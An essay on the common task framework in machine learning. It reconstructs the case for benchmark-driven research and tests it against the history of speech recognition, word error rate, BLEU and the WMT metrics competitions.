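# The common task framework as a defence of benchmark-driven research

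## What a common task is, and what its defenders claim

Most machine learning research relies on benchmarks. A benchmark combines a task, a dataset and a metric, which researchers use to score and rank their methods. A common task is the organised form of this practice, in which an organiser defines one problem and many groups compete on the same data for the best score on a fixed metric. The scoring usually uses test data that the entrants have not trained on. Speech recognition, machine translation and image recognition all developed through common tasks.

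Critics of such arrangements say that researchers take up a problem because a benchmark for it exists, not because the problem matters. People in the field confirm that the incentive is real. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, describe an "iron rule" of machine learning, under which a new algorithm is justified largely by beating the best score so far on a relevant benchmark. Someone who works on a problem without a benchmark has no score to beat. Church and Liberman (2021), who also defend the method, repeat in *The Future of Computational Linguistics* Church's earlier complaint that the literature "is turning into a giant leaderboard", with little room for insight or explanation.

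In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt lists the standard criticisms of benchmarks, including narrow research aims, gaming, bias and poor transfer to the real world, and grants them all. He finds the scientific case for benchmarks unclear. The defence therefore accepts that benchmarks narrow research, but holds that the narrowing produced something worthwhile.

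### The parts of a common task

In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the statistician David Donoho (2023) lists four parts of a common task: a shared public dataset, a prescribed and quantified measure of performance, enrolled competitors who try to outdo one another on that measure, and a public leaderboard. MNIST, a benchmark from 1998, is a simple example. The data are small greyscale images of handwritten digits, the task is to name the digit, and the metric is the share of images that a program names correctly. A public leaderboard still tracks the results, although the best methods now reach about 99.87 per cent and researchers consider the problem solved.

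Mark Liberman, a linguist who founded the Linguistic Data Consortium to supply researchers with shared speech and text, adds in Language Log's *Reliability* (2015) that the organisers publish the scoring method and a large collection of training data but withhold similar examples for the test. A neutral third party, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, often runs the test.

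The neutral scorer stops entrants from choosing the comparison that makes them look best. *Benchmarking* (Church, Liberman and Kordoni, 2021) collects abstracts of talks on the history of such tests. In one, the engineer John Mashey recalls the computer chip market of the 1980s, which had no neutral scorer. Vendors ran the same programs on different inputs, so customers could not compare the results. Some companies cheated with compilers that recognised the popular test programs and gave them special treatment. In 1988 four rival firms founded a consortium, SPEC, with common rules. Because competitors ran it, outsiders asked whether they could be trusted to police themselves, and Mashey counts credibility among the problems SPEC had to manage.

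Hidden test data guard against a different failure, in which a program scores perfectly on examples it has already seen. A benchmark can lack both safeguards. Many are sets of files on the internet that include the test answers and have no organiser.

### What a test score estimates

Suppose a program stores every training image of a digit with its label. It makes no mistakes on the training data, but when a new image matches none of the stored ones, it can only guess among ten digits, and it gets about nine in ten of these images wrong. Researchers therefore fit the model to the training data and score it on separate test data, which statisticians call the holdout method.

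The score on the test data is the empirical error, which is the average loss over the test items. For a model f and n test items with inputs xᵢ and correct answers yᵢ, it is

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where the loss ℓ says how bad each answer is. Let ℓ be 1 for a wrong digit and 0 for a right one. A model that mislabels 80 of 1,000 test images then has an empirical error of 8 per cent. What researchers want to know is the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], the average loss over the whole population from which the test images came. Nobody can compute that, because nobody has all the images, and the empirical error serves as an estimate of it.

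The precision of the estimate depends partly on n, the number of test images. With 1,000 independent images, the usual 95 per cent margin around the 8 per cent error rate is about 1.7 percentage points either way. With 100 images, the margin is more than 5 points, and a rival with a 10 per cent error rate could easily be the better model. With 10,000 images, it falls to about half a point, and a two-point lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

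Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions for treating the empirical error as the expected error. The test data must be independent of the models, the test items must be independent draws from one fixed distribution, and there must be enough of them. Hiding the test data protects the first condition. Once a test set is public, entrants can adjust their models to it over many rounds without training on it directly, and their scores may stop matching how the models would perform on new data. Hardt remarks that researchers should have locked test sets in a vault, according to statistical theory, but put them online instead. In theory, that should have ruined the benchmarks. The history of ImageNet, the image collection at the centre of the 2010s boom in neural networks, best shows how much damage it did.

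### Data, code and challenges

Donoho credits fast progress to three practices combined, not to competition alone: data sharing, code sharing that lets a stranger re-execute the complete workflow exactly, and the challenge, his word for a common task. A field with all three reaches what he calls frictionless reproducibility, where a researcher hears of a result, reruns the experiment within minutes and starts to modify it. He sets out in a table how the process stalls if any one practice is missing.

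| What the field has | What it lacks | What this blocks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and code sharing | Challenges | There is no defined task | Exploratory data analysis |
| Data sharing and challenges | Code sharing | Groups cannot build on one another's code | Netflix Challenge; DARPA biometric challenges |
| Code sharing and challenges | Data sharing | There is no common dataset | Clinical research on human subjects |

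The first row is the least obvious, and Donoho says he came to believe in it against his inclinations. A challenge turns a vague interest into a specific problem and reduces a contribution to one number, which gives other people a reason to reproduce the work and try to improve on it. Liberman had made a similar observation about medicine. The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative shares its data, but in his view it lacks well-defined metrics for comparing methods.

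The second row of Donoho's table is awkward for the defence. Netflix offered a million dollars for better predictions of what its customers would like, and the teams did not generally share code. DARPA, the US defence research agency that took up common tasks in the 1980s, also let contestants in some challenges keep their methods confidential. The leaderboard in such a contest shows who won but not how, and Donoho adds that a winning entry may be a set of random tweaks that came first by luck. Yet he also cites the improvement in those early challenges as proof of what the paradigm can do. Either code sharing matters less than he thinks, or entrants passed on their methods in some other way. Donoho based the table on decades of watching the field and did not measure rates of progress with and without each practice, so it cannot settle the question.

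### Target and score

The target is the property that researchers want to improve, such as the quality of a translation, and the score stands in for it. Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow a distinction from the computational linguist David Schlangen between a task as people describe it, such as "language translation", and the benchmark's version of it, such as a set of English texts paired with German ones. The holdout method supports conclusions about the benchmark's version. Extending those conclusions to translation in general requires further evidence, and often a criterion, which is an independent and more trusted measure of the target that bilingual readers could supply for translation. Psychologists discuss this step under the name of construct validity.

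Church and Liberman describe a benchmark whose scores may not measure what researchers want. WordNet is a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms and links the sets by relations such as "is a kind of". Researchers would like programs that extend it. To test candidates, they randomly split the existing links into training, validation and test sets and ask each program to predict the links in the test set. But synonymy is very nearly transitive, so if the training data link A to B and B to C but not A to C, the link from A to C is probably in the test set. A program can therefore score very well by inferring which links were held out. Every link it finds this way was already in WordNet, and Church and Liberman doubt that the methods with good scores will improve the database's coverage. The scores are calculated correctly, and a neutral scorer with a sealed test set would have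 reported the same ones.

### The defence in five premises

Liberman, Donoho, Church and Hardt defend benchmarks for different purposes, and none of them sets out the whole argument, so the version below is reconstructed from their writings.

1. Coordination premise: a shared task and score let separate groups compare and build on one another's work.
2. Replication premise: what a benchmark shows about methods, above all their ranking, holds on new data.
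3. Validity premise: a better score means more of the target.
4. Causal premise: shared benchmarks were a main cause of progress in the fields that used them.
5. Transfer premise: interpretability and robustness research can meet the conditions behind the earlier successes.

Coordination has the widest support among the four. The abstract of a talk to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, AAAS (2011), apparently Liberman's own, says that DARPA's evaluations began as insurance against fraud and proved "an extraordinarily effective way to foster technical communication". It suggests that the largest effects may be lower barriers to entry and faster exchange of results. Donoho agrees, if the groups share code. Church and Liberman report a case that is evidence against the opening charge. Colleagues told them in private that the field was slow to appreciate neural networks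 because it had no way to check whether they were a good idea, and shared benchmarks later provided one. This is hearsay, but if it is true, a fixed problem made researchers more open to different solutions.

Among the defenders, only Hardt claims that results replicate, and he limits the claim to rankings. He reports that the order of image-recognition models on one dataset largely holds on others, but their accuracy figures do not. Donoho's claim of reproducibility is weaker, because rerunning the same code on the same data confirms that a group reported its result correctly but doesn't show whether the result would hold elsewhere.

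None of the defenders argues outright for the validity premise. Liberman's abstract in Church and colleagues credits DARPA's programme with turning speech recognition and machine translation from science fiction into everyday fact, which presupposes that rising scores went with better systems. Donoho promises "much higher performance on the task metric" and then points to working products. Hardt accepts that test scores give a skewed picture of what models can do, and Church and Liberman warn that benchmarks often draw training and test data from the same population, which makes performance look better than it will to real users. The defence still needs the premise, because if it fails, coordination only helps many groups raise a score that doesn't track better systems.

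Liberman makes the most direct causal claim. In the same abstract, he attributes the programme's sustained success to the common task method, which allowed decades of small improvements before anyone could sell the results. Church (2017), in *Emerging trends*, makes a narrower claim about funding. Charles Wayne restarted US funding for speech and language research in the mid-1980s with an emphasis on evaluation, and Church holds that no other sort of programme could have won support at the time. This would make evaluation a cause of progress even if it were a mediocre way to do science, because the alternative was no funding. Donoho argues that recent progress could not have come within a decade without his three practices, and that some other technique would have taken the leading role if deep learning had not. Hardt calls benchmarks an undeniable driver of progress but treats their success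 as an observation made in hindsight. The obvious rival explanations are faster hardware and larger datasets, and Church and Liberman name both among the reasons for today's successes.

Donoho makes the boldest claim about other fields, expecting the three practices to speed up work in "whatever research field" adopts them. One of his examples shows how a common task can score something other than prediction. Stephen Ruberg and colleagues asked more than a hundred competitors to find hidden subgroups in synthetic data, as a step towards better analysis of clinical trials. The organisers knew the right answer because they had generated the data. The 2011 abstract offers DARPA's experience to other sciences only as a "partial" model. Hardt notes that on benchmarks combining many language tasks, adding a few weak models can change the order of the top ones, so the old stability of rankings does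 not carry over even within machine learning.

None of these works argues that the transfer premise holds for interpretability or robustness in particular. Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained model produces its outputs, often by examining its internal computations. Nobody planted the structure inside an ordinary trained model, so a scorer has no answer key like the one Ruberg's organisers held. Robustness is how well a model keeps performing when an adversary alters its inputs or when the inputs come from changed conditions. A model can have an excellent average score on test items from the familiar population and still fail in those cases.

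## Speech recognition: how a shared score coordinated a field

Speech recognition is the founding case of the common task. In the 1980s the US government resumed funding for it on the condition that research groups be tested regularly on shared data, and error rates fell for years afterwards. The coordination premise should hold here if it holds anywhere.

### Pierce's criticism and the funding gap

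In 1966 John Pierce, a Bell Labs executive who had supervised the team that built the first transistor, chaired a US committee on machine translation, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* (Cieri, Liberman and colleagues, 2022) summarises its findings. The committee thought the country had enough human translators. It found that readers of machine translations took longer and understood less, and that correcting the machine's output cost more than paying a person to do the translation. It advised the government to support linguistics as a science, but not in the hope of better machine translation. According to *Why Human Language Technology (almost) works* (Liberman, 2015), US funding for machine translation then went to zero for more than twenty years.

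In a 1969 letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*, Pierce turned to speech recognition and compared its appeal to funders with that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. He also criticised the field's methods, writing that "the work has been an experience, not an experiment." The typical researcher, he said, built an elaborate system that did very little or failed in some obscure way, and nobody gained any sure knowledge from it.

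DARPA nevertheless funded a Speech Understanding Research project in the early 1970s. It ended the funding after three years because the project looked like a failure, and Liberman counts 1975 to 1986 as a period without any US research funding for speech recognition or machine translation. The gap may have been shorter, since Olive's (2006) timeline of DARPA's work has the project running until 1976 and new spoken language programmes starting in 1983. Other language research may have kept its funding during the gap. In interviews for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), senior language-processing researchers remember DARPA giving "patient money" to a few US institutions, without requiring deliverables, in the years before benchmarks.

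The 1970s project was not a scientific failure either. In *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, Reddy describes two systems from his group at Carnegie Mellon University whose ideas outlasted it. Dragon was among the first systems to treat speech as a hidden Markov process, a sequence of unobserved states that each produce sounds with certain probabilities. Harpy introduced beam search, a method that follows only the most promising word sequences and that researchers used for decades. The field therefore had some of its winning ideas by 1976, but it lacked the computing power to exploit them and, if the defenders are right, a way to identify them.

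### Wayne's programme

Around 1985 Charles Wayne, on loan to DARPA from the National Security Agency, designed a programme that answered Pierce's complaint about method. The date is uncertain because AI Magazine (2020) lists him as a DARPA programme manager only from 1988. In Liberman's account of the design, DARPA consulted the researchers and published a detailed evaluation plan, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote the scoring software and released it at the start. Besides the usual training data, entrants received a practice test set to use between the official evaluations on hidden data. They had to reveal their methods to DARPA and to one another when they presented their results. Each cycle ended in a workshop where, as Cieri and colleagues report, participants discussed even the scoring criteria and changed course if they needed to.

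Most of these ideas were older. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that Bill Highleyman had outlined many of them by 1959 in a thesis on handwritten characters. *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) reports that researchers in information retrieval had promoted shared tasks since the 1960s. DARPA had the money and authority to make these ideas the norm.

Even so, it was hard to win support for the programme. Sceptics who agreed with Pierce replied that nobody can turn water into gasoline, whatever they measure. Speech researchers complained that the programme was like being in first grade again, with someone telling them exactly what to do and then testing them over and over.

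The tasks were narrow at first. Lippmann (1997), in *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, describes an early one, Resource Management, in which 109 speakers read queries to a naval database, such as "Are there fourteen ships at sea". It had about four hours of speech and a 1,000-word vocabulary. *Speech Recognition by Machine, A Review* (2010) names the main contributors to DARPA's 1,000-word programme as Carnegie Mellon, BBN, Lincoln Labs, SRI, MIT and AT&T Bell Labs. These university laboratories, contractors and a telephone company had different interests in speech and no common employer.

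### Word error rate

The groups competed on word error rate. To calculate it, the scoring software lines up a recogniser's output with a reference transcript of what the speaker said, choosing the alignment with the fewest errors. It then counts the words that the recogniser replaced with other words (substitutions, S), left out (deletions, D) or added (insertions, I), and divides the total by the number of words in the reference, N:

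WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a speaker says "please list all the ships that left port on Monday", which is ten words long. The recogniser outputs "please list all ships that left the port on Sunday". It dropped "the" before "ships", added "the" before "port" and replaced "Monday" with "Sunday". The word error rate is (1 + 1 + 1) / 10, or 30 per cent. Because insertions count as errors but do not change the number of words spoken, a recogniser that outputs enough extra words can score above 100 per cent.

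A computer can calculate this number in moments, without anyone judging whether a transcript is good. But the formula weights every word equally. A user who wanted the list of ships would not care about the two mistakes with "the", whereas the third mistake produces a list for the wrong day.

### How the tests coordinated the groups

Liberman's first explanation for the programme's success is that it protected the funders. A neutral scorer made it "glamour-and-deceit-proof", so DARPA could risk starting it, and falling error rates gave DARPA a reason to continue. This explains how the field survived, but not why the research went well.

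Liberman's second explanation is frequent self-testing. The scoring software was automatic and public, so researchers could use it at any time, and those who had objected to two tests a year began testing themselves every hour. They could make a small change, score the system again and keep the change if the error rate fell. Liberman calls this hill climbing and says that most progress came from many small improvements, and that a gain of 1 per cent was reason to celebrate.

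Gains that small are hard to distinguish from chance. One Resource Management test had 300 sentences with 2,561 words. If errors on different words were independent, an error rate of 3.6 per cent on a test of that size would have a 95 per cent margin of about 0.7 percentage points either way. A 1 per cent cut in that error rate is less than 0.04 points. Comparing two versions of a system on the same sentences can reveal smaller differences than this margin suggests, but researchers who test every hour will still keep some changes that happen to suit the practice data. The hidden test data limited the harm from such changes.

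The exchange of methods matters most for the coordination premise. Wayne's disclosure rule required entrants to describe their innovations and say how much each one affected performance, so that everyone could adopt what worked and avoid what did not, as Cieri and colleagues report. Rivals could then try an idea on the same data and see whether they got a similar gain. This takes more effort than rerunning code, but it lets one group build on another's work. The rule may therefore explain how early DARPA challenges produced progress without the shared code that Donoho considers necessary.

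A critic provides good evidence that the groups learned from one another. Sparck Jones (2001), in *Automatic language and information processing*, considered DARPA's style of evaluation too limited, but she credited the speech evaluations with leading groups to converge on an effective general technology, hidden Markov models, and with significantly improving performance through competition. Each group might have discovered the merits of these models alone, but Reddy recalls that using them for language was controversial. Linguists knew that no natural language fits such a simple grammar, and experts in artificial intelligence doubted that so simple a model could represent higher-level knowledge. Argument alone was unlikely to settle this, but a shared score let people adopt the models because they made fewer errors, even if they still thought them a poor theory of language.

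The score also favoured statistical methods. Liberman describes a feedback loop in which every program has to interpret the same ambiguous evidence, which rewards statistical guessing. Statistical methods need as much training data as possible, which makes shared data more valuable. The task therefore brought the groups together partly by making the same kind of research worthwhile for all of them.

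Liberman says that taking part became so valuable that many groups joined without funding. Their participation is stronger evidence of its value than that of the funded groups, which had to take the tests to get DARPA's money. Unfunded groups must have expected to gain something else, such as data, ideas or a credible comparison with the best systems.

Sharing data required an institution as well as a rule. According to Cieri and colleagues, even the largest companies in the early 1990s could not easily afford enough speech and text data, and smaller companies and universities risked exclusion. Owners kept their collections to themselves or distributed them on inconsistent terms. DARPA therefore supported the founding of the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania in 1992 and required it to become self-supporting through fees. By 2022 its catalogue held more than 900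 collections.

The practice spread to research on written language. According to Liberman, none of the 34 presentations at a 1983 conference on applied language processing used a published dataset or a formal metric, while all 274 at a leading conference in 2010 used published data and evaluation methods. Some researchers had little choice about adopting the practice. The researchers in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* date the rise of benchmarks in their field to the late 1990s and early 2000s, and one attributes the focus on metrics to Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001 and wanted to see numbers from the projects he funded.

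### Error rates on named collections

Over roughly four years, the best word error rate on Resource Management fell from about 20 per cent to 3.6 per cent. Lippmann, who worked at Lincoln Laboratory, explains that this low rate depended on a grammar that limited which words could come next, leaving the recognisers with the equivalent of about 60 equally likely choices at each point. Without the grammar, when any of the 1,000 words could come next, the best error rate was 17 per cent.

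The organisers then moved to harder material, including questions about air travel, sentences from the business press, and spontaneous telephone conversations on set topics from a collection called Switchboard. A recogniser with state-of-the-art results on *Wall Street Journal* sentences at first had an error rate of about 67 per cent on Switchboard. By 1997 the best systems had error rates of roughly 40 per cent. Lippmann compared results like these with the performance of human listeners.

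| Material | Machine word error rate | Human word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Resource Management, with grammar | 3.6% | 0.1% (one listener) |
| Resource Management, without grammar | 17% | 2% (on comparable nonsense sentences) |
| Business news, close microphone | 6.6% | About 0.4% (majority vote of three) |
| Business news, cheap microphone | About 24% | 0.8% (majority vote of three) |
| Switchboard conversations | 43% | 4% (transcribers) |

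Machines made far more errors than people on every task, and changes that barely affected people could multiply the machines' errors. In one experiment on speaking style, people held a telephone conversation and later read a transcript of it aloud. The recogniser got 52.6 per cent of the words wrong in the conversation and 28.8 per cent in the reading. On newspaper sentences read by American and British speakers, three recognisers had an average error rate of 12.6 per cent, compared with 2.6 per cent for native listeners and 7.4 per cent for Dutch listeners who had learned English as a foreign language.

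Even these comparisons overstate how well the machines did. Lippmann took the best recogniser for each collection, but no single system had done well on all of them, because researchers tuned their systems to one task and the systems generally did worse on others. A low error rate on one collection was therefore weak evidence of how well a system would do on another. Ten years later, *Historical Development and Future Directions in Speech Recognition and Understanding* (Baker, Deng and colleagues, 2007) still reported that performance could drop significantly when the audio differed even slightly from the training conditions.

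The organisers included the problem in their tests. The 1994 evaluation had sentences with car noise, and the cheap microphone came from an official DARPA evaluation in 1995. In the noisier conditions, recognisers that did not adjust for the noise got more than 40 per cent of the words wrong. One that first adapted to a sample of the noise got 12.8 per cent wrong in the noisiest condition, where people got about 1 per cent wrong. Once noise was part of the test, groups had a reason to work on it and a way to compare their solutions. But the noise was steady and the researchers had samples of it in advance, which made the problem easier than dealing with noise in ordinary life.

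Liberman says that progress on Switchboard stalled around 2000, at error rates of 20 to 30 per cent. Progress later resumed, and Reddy links significant reductions in the error rate to combining deep neural networks with the older hidden Markov models. In 2016 Microsoft researchers claimed that their system had reached human parity on Switchboard. IBM researchers argued that the human error rate was lower, and Microsoft repeated its claim in 2017 after improving its system further.

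Claims of this kind depend on how researchers measure human performance. Lippmann's figure of 4 per cent comes from individual transcribers, among them court reporters and temporary employees. In other tests he found that taking a majority vote among listeners, or correcting their spelling, sometimes halved the human error rate. The same machine output could therefore match one human standard and contain twice as many errors as another. Switchboard also covers only one kind of telephone conversation, and the earlier results give no reason to expect parity there to carry over to other microphones, accents or background noise. Church and Hestness make the general point that an evaluation may find no difference between people and a machine even when the machine could not pass for a person.

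### Sparck Jones's objection

Sparck Jones accepted word error rate as a measure of transcription but objected that, except in dictation, a transcript is rarely what the user wants. Speech recognition is usually one part of a larger system, and the evaluations did not test the assumption that a better transcript would improve the whole system.

A system that searches recordings for a topic normally leaves word order and small words such as "the" out of its index, so many of the mistakes included in the word error rate make no difference to the search. A measure of errors in the search terms would be more suitable. Once the transcripts are fairly good, the search method matters far more than the recogniser, and users who need the exact words can listen to the recording.

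Her second example is a telephone service for flight information. If the recogniser catches only part of the caller's request, the system can ask about the rest. She sketches two dialogues, one with perfect transcription and one without, in which the system has the same information after the same number of turns. The recogniser with more errors would rank lower on the benchmark but serve this caller equally well.

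Dictation software is stronger evidence for her view than she claimed. Dragon NaturallySpeaking took fifteen years to develop. Reddy and his co-authors, one of whom led that work, say it was distinguished by simplified algorithms that performed well for the amount of computation they used, not by a lower error rate. The company wanted the best recognition that could run in real time on an ordinary desktop computer. Its customers needed speed and an affordable price, which word error rate does not measure.

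The defenders' closest reply to her paper predates it. In 1985 David Pallett of the National Bureau of Standards, which later became NIST, conceded that no available test could fully characterise a speech recogniser. Liberman quotes his argument that tests with shared data and documented procedures still have "informative, though limited, predictive power", while poorly documented tests on private data provide little objective information. Pallett compares the benchmark with what people would use without it, and the benchmark does well by that comparison. His argument does not show that groups should keep optimising the same score once recognition is good enough for a given use.

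A defender could add that word error rate was useful for coordination because it did not depend on the application. Groups working on dictation, search and travel enquiries could all compete on it, whereas a measure of errors in search terms would have suited only the search groups. Sparck Jones also wanted to keep organised evaluations with many teams, but she wanted to bring real users into them, at least where the basic technology already worked.

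Some speech researchers later came closer to her view. Baker and colleagues called shared data and rigorous benchmark evaluations "critical" to the field, but they also proposed a new challenge in which systems would take listening comprehension tests alongside children in the first to third grades. It would give more weight to whether the systems recognised the words that carry information, and less to raw word error rate.

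Her objection therefore weakens the validity premise but not the coordination premise. The groups did compare and build on one another's work, but they were working partly towards a score that mattered less to users as recognition improved.

### Why speech was an easy case

In speech recognition, people can check a transcript against the words spoken, an advantage that most research problems lack. When speakers read from a prepared text, the organisers know the words in advance and a listener only has to confirm that the speaker said them. Lippmann puts the error rate of the reference transcripts for *Wall Street Journal* sentences below 0.4 per cent, at a time when good recognisers made errors on more than 5 per cent of words. With a reference that accurate, groups had little reason to dispute who had done better.

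Conversation is harder to transcribe because people abandon sentences, talk over one another and cough. To validate about 14,000 words of Switchboard, linguists and speech scientists listened repeatedly to both sides of each call, examined the sound waves and voted on the difficult passages. As recognisers improve on such material, mistakes in the reference transcript account for a larger share of the counted errors. Yet the experts were trying to establish a fact, which words the speaker had said, and groups that disagreed about grammar, statistics or the purpose of the technology could accept the same answer. Translators have no such fact to establish. Sparck Jones gives an English sentence with three different, legitimate Japanese translations.

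## Machine translation: scoring a target that people judge differently

A sentence can have several good translations, and readers may disagree about which is best, so machine translation lacks the agreed answer that made speech recognition easy to score. Word error rate counts differences from a transcript, but counting differences from a single reference translation penalises good translations that use other words. If common tasks need an agreed answer, they should fail for machine translation.

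One alternative is to ask people to rate the translations. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues at IBM (2002) objected in *BLEU* that this could take months, while developers needed to check the effect of daily changes to their systems. They proposed an automatic score, BLEU (bilingual evaluation understudy), to stand in for human judges when developers needed quick or frequent evaluations. The score is based on the idea that the closer a machine translation is to a professional human translation, the better it is.

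### How BLEU works

BLEU compares the machine's output, called the candidate, with one or more human translations, called references. It counts how many of the candidate's n-grams (sequences of n words) also occur in a reference, then divides that count by the total number of n-grams in the candidate to get the precision.

Repeating common words can give a bad translation high precision. In the IBM group's example, the candidate is "the the the the the the the", and the references are "The cat is on the mat" and "There is a cat on the mat". All seven words occur in a reference, so the ordinary precision is 7/7. BLEU instead clips each word's count to the most times that word occurs in any single reference. "The" occurs twice in the first reference and once in the second, so its count is clipped from seven to two, and the precision becomes 2/7.

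A more realistic candidate, for a Chinese sentence with three references, begins "It is a guide to action which ensures that the military" and ends "always obeys the commands of the party". Of its 18 words, 17 match, all except "obeys". Ten of its 17 word pairs match, as do 7 of its 16 three-word sequences and 4 of its 15 four-word sequences. Papineni and colleagues took matching single words as a sign that a translation has the right content, and longer matches as a sign that it reads fluently.

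Precision also favours short outputs. If the candidate is just "of the", both words match and so does the pair. The usual remedy is to measure recall, the share of the reference words that the candidate includes, but this goes wrong with several references. When they read "I always do", "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do", the candidate "I always invariably perpetually do" has the highest recall, although it is a poor translation. BLEU uses a brevity penalty instead:

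BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

Here c is the total number of words in the candidate translations across the test set. The reference length r is the total number of words in the references, counting for each sentence only the reference closest in length to the candidate. If c is 9,000 and r is 10,000, the penalty multiplies the score by about 0.89.

The full formula is

BLEU = BP · exp(Σ wₙ log pₙ), summed over n = 1 to N

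where pₙ is the clipped precision for sequences of n words. The standard version has N = 4 and gives each length a weight wₙ of 1/4, which amounts to taking the geometric mean of the four precisions. The candidate about the military has 18 words, as does the closest reference, so its brevity penalty is 1 and its score is

(17/18 × 10/17 × 7/16 × 4/15)^(1/4) ≈ 0.50

The geometric mean is zero if any of the four precisions is zero, which can easily happen in a single sentence. BLEU therefore adds up the matches over a whole test set before dividing. Papineni and colleagues conceded that the score would often be wrong about individual sentences. For example, a system loses its longer matches if it writes "East Asian economy" when every reference has "economy of East Asia". They expected such errors to affect all systems alike and cancel out in comparisons.

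### The original validation

The IBM group checked BLEU against human judgement using translations of Chinese news by three commercial systems and two people, one a native speaker of English and the other a native speaker of neither English nor Chinese. Ten native English speakers rated a sample of the translations from 1 to 5 for readability and fluency. Ten native Chinese speakers who lived in the United States rated the same sample. BLEU scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the English speakers' ratings and 0.96 with the Chinese speakers', where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship. BLEU also ranked two systems with nearly equal ratings in the right order.

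A single outlier can produce a high correlation over five points. Suppose four systems have BLEU scores of 30, 31, 32 and 33 (researchers usually multiply the score by 100) and human ratings of 72, 70, 73 and 71 out of 100. The correlation is zero, so BLEU is useless for choosing among them. Add a much worse fifth system, with a BLEU score of 10 and a rating of 40, and the correlation rises to 0.99.

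In the IBM test, the two human translators scored 19 and 26 and the three machines scored between 5 and 9, so the gap between people and machines accounts for much of the correlation. The metric also ranked the three machines correctly, which is better evidence, but a random ranking would be correct one time in six.

### Where BLEU went wrong

BLEU does not check where in a sentence a match occurs. The candidate about the military consists of eight blocks, such as "it is a guide to action" and "of the party", and reordering them breaks none of the matches. All 40,320 orders score at least 0.50, including "of the party which obeys commands the always ensures that the military it is a guide to action".

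Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006) made this criticism in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* and then examined real evaluations. In NIST's 2005 test of Arabic–English translation, the entry that human judges ranked first came sixth by BLEU. BLEU also underrated a rule-based system compared with statistical ones. The scoring errors that were supposed to cancel out therefore did not do so between systems of different designs. Callison-Burch and his colleagues still accepted BLEU for tracking small changes to a single system.

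Reiter (2018) came to a similar view in *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, which covers 284 correlations from 34 papers. He concluded that the evidence supports using BLEU to diagnose translation systems, as the IBM group intended, but not to judge individual texts, to evaluate tasks other than translation or to test scientific hypotheses. The last restriction is serious for a benchmark, because researchers who claim their method translates better than a rival's are testing a hypothesis.

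In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) found that outliers like the terrible fifth system had distorted the published tests of metrics. One such system could make a metric look reliable even if it ranked the good systems poorly. Researchers trying to improve on the state of the art mostly need to compare good systems, and BLEU's high correlations gave them little assurance about those comparisons.

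### A competition for metrics

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a common task for choosing the score. In its metrics task, competing metrics score the translations from WMT's main competition, and the organisers rank the metrics by how well their scores agree with human ratings of the same translations. In 2022 the organisers put "Stop using BLEU" in the title of their report and recommended neural metrics.

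*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman et al., 2025) covers 48 metrics and 16 language pairs, with around 20 translation systems for each pair. For most pairs, annotators marked the errors in a translation and then rated it from 0 (broken) to 100 (perfect).

The organisers measured each metric's agreement with the raters at two levels. At the system level, they checked whether the metric's scores and the raters' scores favoured the same system in each pair of translation systems, with similar certainty. Ignoring certainty gave almost the same results. By that simpler count, BLEU agreed with the raters on 77 per cent of pairs and the language model GPT-4.1 on 85 per cent, where guessing would give 50. At the segment level, they measured how often a metric ordered two translations of the same passage as the raters did, including ties.

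| Metric | Basis of the score | System level | System level, without systems likely to be tuned to metrics | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Matching word sequences | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.543 |
| chrF | Matching character sequences | 0.789 | 0.786 | 0.554 |
| YiSi-1 | Similarity of meaning to the reference | 0.791 | 0.789 | 0.558 |
| COMET22 | Neural network trained on past human ratings | 0.709 | 0.770 | 0.539 |
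| GPT-4.1 | Language model asked for a rating, without a reference | 0.849 | 0.840 | 0.489 |
| Sentinel-cand | Neural network that sees only the translation | 0.572 | 0.684 | 0.494 |

These results don't fit a simple progression from a bad metric to better ones. COMET22, one of the neural metrics that were supposed to replace BLEU, did worse than BLEU at the system level. GPT-4.1 did best at the system level, but on individual passages it did slightly worse than Sentinel-cand, which the organisers included to reveal problems with the evaluation because it cannot measure whether a translation is accurate. Lavie and colleagues call the strength of the older metrics surprising. They suggest that harder texts, longer passages and a wider range of languages may have contributed, but they have not established the cause.

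They also calculated that a difference in BLEU must reach 0.87 points to give 80 per cent confidence that it is statistically significant, which is more than the half point researchers commonly accept. For the same confidence that human raters would find a significant difference, it must reach 3 points. A group whose gain falls between those figures has a result that is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of test sentences, but it still doesn't know whether readers would notice the improvement. Researchers who make small, successive improvements, as the speech researchers did, will mostly see gains of less than 3 points.

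BLEU's founding assumption, that a translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one, has also become less reliable. For English–Russian, English–Chinese and Czech–German, human raters in 2025 ranked the professional reference translations in the middle, below those of several machines. A translation that is better than the reference can lose points for differing from it. BLEU's system-level agreement with the raters was 0.151 lower on these three language pairs than on five pairs where the reference ranked first. Several language models that score translations without references agreed with the raters more closely on the three pairs than on the five. The two groups of pairs differ in other ways too, but this contrast between BLEU and the language models is what one would expect if weak references were lowering BLEU's agreement.

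### Tuning systems to the metric

Developers can use a metric to produce translations as well as to score them. Some train a system with the metric as part of its reward. Others have the system generate many translations of a passage and keep the one that scores best on the metric. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned entrants that the automatic ranking might favour systems that choose outputs in this way, and that the ranking from human ratings would replace it.

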